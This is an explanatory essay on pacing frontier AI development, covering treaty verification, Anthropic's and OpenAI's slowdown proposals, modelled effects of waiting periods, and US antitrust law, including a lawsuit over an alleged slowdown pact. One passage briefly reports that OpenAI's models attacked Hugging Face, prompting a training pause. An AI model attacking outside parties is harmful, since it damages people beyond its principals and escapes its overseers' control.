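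*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could overlap. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a one-in-four chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch 82 per cent of violations, and the penalty needed in the ten-developer example would fall from 10 to about 3. Real layers would sometimes fail together, for instance if a state bribed the inspectors and also tampered with their devices. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested, and it would have to work without exposing model weights, since China is unlikely to accept inspections that reveal them.

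Better algorithms are even harder to verify, because a researcher can develop many of them on a small cluster or memorize them and take them elsewhere. They also make limits on computing power less effective. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above the size needed for a dangerous model, initially 90,000 chips running for three months. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by two-thirds each year, the same model takes 30,000 chips a year later and 10,000 the year after that. The treaty's limit then has to keep falling, and inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites.

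Arms control offers a partial precedent. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. They left much that satellites couldn't count unrestricted, including the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added warheads. An AI treaty that limited chips but not algorithms could likewise push developers towards work that inspectors can't see, though it would still slow anyone who needed large-scale computing to test new ideas.

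*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain among the measures that governments must begin early, before a treaty is in place. If manufacturers sell a million advanced chips a year for five years before anyone keeps a register, inspectors who later account for 98 per cent of those five million will still be missing 100,000, enough to fill the 128-megawatt data centre.

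## Agreed slowing among rival AI companies, and competition law

Even if rival developers could check each other's restraint, they would first have to agree on it, and American competition law makes it legally risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for something close to such an agreement.

### From an open letter to a three-step plan

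By June, Anthropic's in-house institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their own successors. The essay said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a market leader was offering to stop work on its most lucrative products if its competitors stopped too.

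On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The petition said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026), but it did not commit its signatories to slowing down.

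OpenAI's leaders also moved towards supporting a slowdown after their company's models attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

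Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models were a "gold mine" for such research, and Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

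1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei warned that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and would need government support.

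*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, agreed too, but does not quote him. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, the American term for competition law. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind some weeks before.

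Trump responded by dismissing calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2026, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*).

### The second essay

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, made the proposal more specific. He wanted a law that would stop developers from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

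Without waiting for such a law, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that the pretraining delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the company's security and safety work was not good enough by January.

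OpenAI's proposal came in the same month, when Pachocki suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would commit not to cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

| Company | What it did alone | What it proposed for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted embedded evaluators, delayed one pretraining run, paused general releases, adopted a 14-day wait | A verified slowdown or pause, limits on the rate of progress, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
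| OpenAI | Paused training after the Hugging Face attack, gave outside assessors limited access | Common limits based on perplexity and other measurements |

### Is this an assurance game?

The companies' statements sound more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for their situation. Anthropic's offer in June to slow down if the others did closely fits the definition of an assurance game.

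A company in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly call for a deal too, because it would also prefer everyone cooperating to nobody cooperating. Calls for a deal therefore don't establish whether the AI companies would keep to one once they knew their rivals had slowed down, and the companies have not yet faced that choice.

Actions that make later cheating harder are better evidence than statements. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did is one such action. OpenAI's narrower access is weaker evidence because it does less to make cheating harder.

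A company's place in the race also affects how to interpret its support for a slowdown. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow down, and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader. A company that is behind gains most if the leaders slow down and it does not, so its support means little until it accepts the same limits.

The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law may be a rare public measure of how far competition lowers a standard. The Straits Times sees it as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors. But Anthropic might have begun with a short trial even without rivals. Investors did not obviously object to the essay either. The company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though possibly for other reasons.

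### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous AI. Its model simulates how progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

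The estimate is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues with the previous model while one pretraining run is delayed. Suppose the delayed model would have made research 6 per cent faster. Working without it for 42 days would leave the company about 2.4 days behind. If the model would have made research 50 per cent faster, the company would be 14 days behind.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The estimates below assume that developers observe it the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

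| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research comes 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by only 37, again because research continues with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, even a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months.

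All these figures come from one model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland stresses that results vary widely around the medians for the waiting periods. The figures also measure only lateness, and six weeks of safety work could lower the risk without postponing anything. Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant for such work, to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the low estimate, since a product can reach customers six weeks late while the research behind it is set back only a few days.

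Some critics think the approach is too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and likens Anthropic's offer to a promise to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he wants an early pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

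Other limits might provide more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies cap the share of their computing power they use to improve capabilities, and that auditors verify how each company uses its computing power. The paper roughly estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Companies could use the freed computing power to serve paying customers, which would make the cap less costly. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which would be difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful.

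Pachocki's perplexity limit uses a single number, but he acknowledged that results are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect advances made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that developers could game it. A developer could make a highly capable model predict text badly in some trivial way, for instance by never using the letter Z.

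### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering the competitors' reasons. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause looks like an output limit, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

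An agreed slowdown can be profitable for AI developers even if it does nothing for safety. Suppose four developers each build a new model every year, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other three. If all four agree to skip a year, each keeps its customers and saves the cost of a new model, while the customers lose a year of improvements. Competition law is designed to keep sellers in this prisoner's dilemma, because buyers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate.

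The American carmakers' joint programme to develop pollution controls is an uncomfortable precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main companies and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to avoid competing with each other and had agreed not to install the equipment before a common date. The companies settled without admitting this. If the allegation was right, cooperation meant to serve the public delayed the introduction of pollution controls.

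The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

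Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. A slowdown designed to solve the collective action problem is therefore more exposed to challenge under the Sherman Act than a vague promise that rivals can ignore.

Showing that the danger is real might not be enough to defend an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risk, which falls largely on people who are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages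 and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction against the conduct and a jury trial, and they hope to represent other consumers in a class action.

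The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the favourable replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that a narrow waiver would be needed for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs take this as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

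When Stan described the case two days after it was filed, no court had tested its claims. The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. Praising a rival's proposal falls short of agreeing to a particular limit. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, even though OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in the month they sued. The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could help their case, depending on what the companies discussed.

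### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption. The best argument for leaving the law alone is that it already permits the cooperation that most clearly helps the public. Companies that share a way to catch deceptive models, or warn each other about an attack, improve their products and can still compete on speed and price. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a 1984 law spares registered joint research ventures from triple damages.

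Several of the Chamber's experts also distrusted exemptions in general, and one recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. An exemption for AI safety could legally protect similar conduct.

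Supporters of an exemption reply that lawful sharing cannot slow a race. If the danger comes from speed, the companies need binding limits, which are what the Sherman Act most clearly threatens. A company may also avoid useful cooperation for fear of a lawsuit, even one it expects to win. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, rather than a general exemption for AI companies. Amodei similarly wants the government to mediate, or at least enable, the companies' discussions.

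Opponents of an antitrust exemption think the strongest AI companies are asking for permission to stop competing. The Trump administration says the companies want to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Criticism also comes from outside Trump's side. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

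This objection is strong because an agreement among the leading companies would not stop a newcomer from catching up. The leaders would then have to abandon the slowdown or ask the government to restrain the newcomer too. If it did, the companies that were ahead when the agreement began would probably stay ahead. Even a sincere slowdown could have this effect, so the objection does not depend on bad faith.

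The disagreement is partly about what the exemption would cover. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would protect only the sharing of information about threats. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, whereas Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Someone could consistently support the Banks–Schiff bill and oppose a broad exemption. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

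The dispute is over who should limit the speed of development. Opponents of an exemption may still think the current speed is unsafe. One of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption because they thought regulation in advance would be better, and Karpf objects to the industry policing itself. Felstead agrees that a legal duty would be the cleanest solution, but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. For people who think the current speed is unsafe, the case for an exemption therefore depends largely on whether they expect Congress to act in time.

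They also disagree about how much the law deters cooperation. OpenAI worked with two rivals for weeks without an exemption, so the law had not stopped them from talking. But the lawsuit came three days after Lehane confirmed this work, and it may make other companies more cautious. None of Anthropic's voluntary steps in November required an agreement with a rival, so they carried little antitrust risk.

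### Four legal routes

| Route | Would it raise the standard? | Would it bind the least willing? | Would it limit collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or review letters | For sharing and testing, but probably not for speed | No | Yes, if agencies examine plans in advance |
| Standards body | Slowly, if members agree | No | Partly, through open procedures |
| Supervised exemption | Possibly, including for speed | Only if they sign | Depends on the supervision |
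| Speed limit set by law | Yes, if the limit is strict enough | Yes, within the country | Yes, though companies could lobby for a weak limit |

**Guidance** would be the quickest option. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, proposes that the two agencies announce they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. But guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit.

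**A standards body** would suit technical questions such as how to test whether a model deceives its users. It could publish its drafts and admit outsiders, which would make a secret deal harder. But if it worked by consensus, the least willing member could weaken each standard. If it decided by vote, companies could pack the meeting with supporters, as the steel conduit makers did.

**A supervised exemption** is the only one of the four that would let companies make an enforceable agreement with each other about speed. To limit collusion, Congress could require officials to attend the meetings, ban any discussion of prices or customers, publish the terms and end the exemption after a few years. A company could still refuse to join, and Underdal's law suggests that the least willing essential member would largely set the pace.

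**A speed limit set by law** needs no agreement between companies, so it largely avoids the antitrust problem. Competitors can also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law does not forbid joint appeals to government. Amodei and Altman could ask Congress for a 90-day waiting period that they might not be able to agree on lawfully in private. If Congress adopted it, the wait would also bind developers that had never supported the idea. Legislation is the best of the four routes to a binding speed limit, while guidance seems sufficient for most safety research.

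A law would not apply to developers abroad, and legislators could set the limit too low or write it to suit the largest companies. A law would also need political support. Stanton notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could pass an AI bill, but that the White House may be unenthusiastic. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him.

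The Trump administration has nevertheless slowed AI companies itself. Fortune reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can therefore slow a developer without an agreement between rivals. But it acted with few published rules, and when officials impose restrictions case by case, a careful company has little assurance that its rivals will face the same ones.
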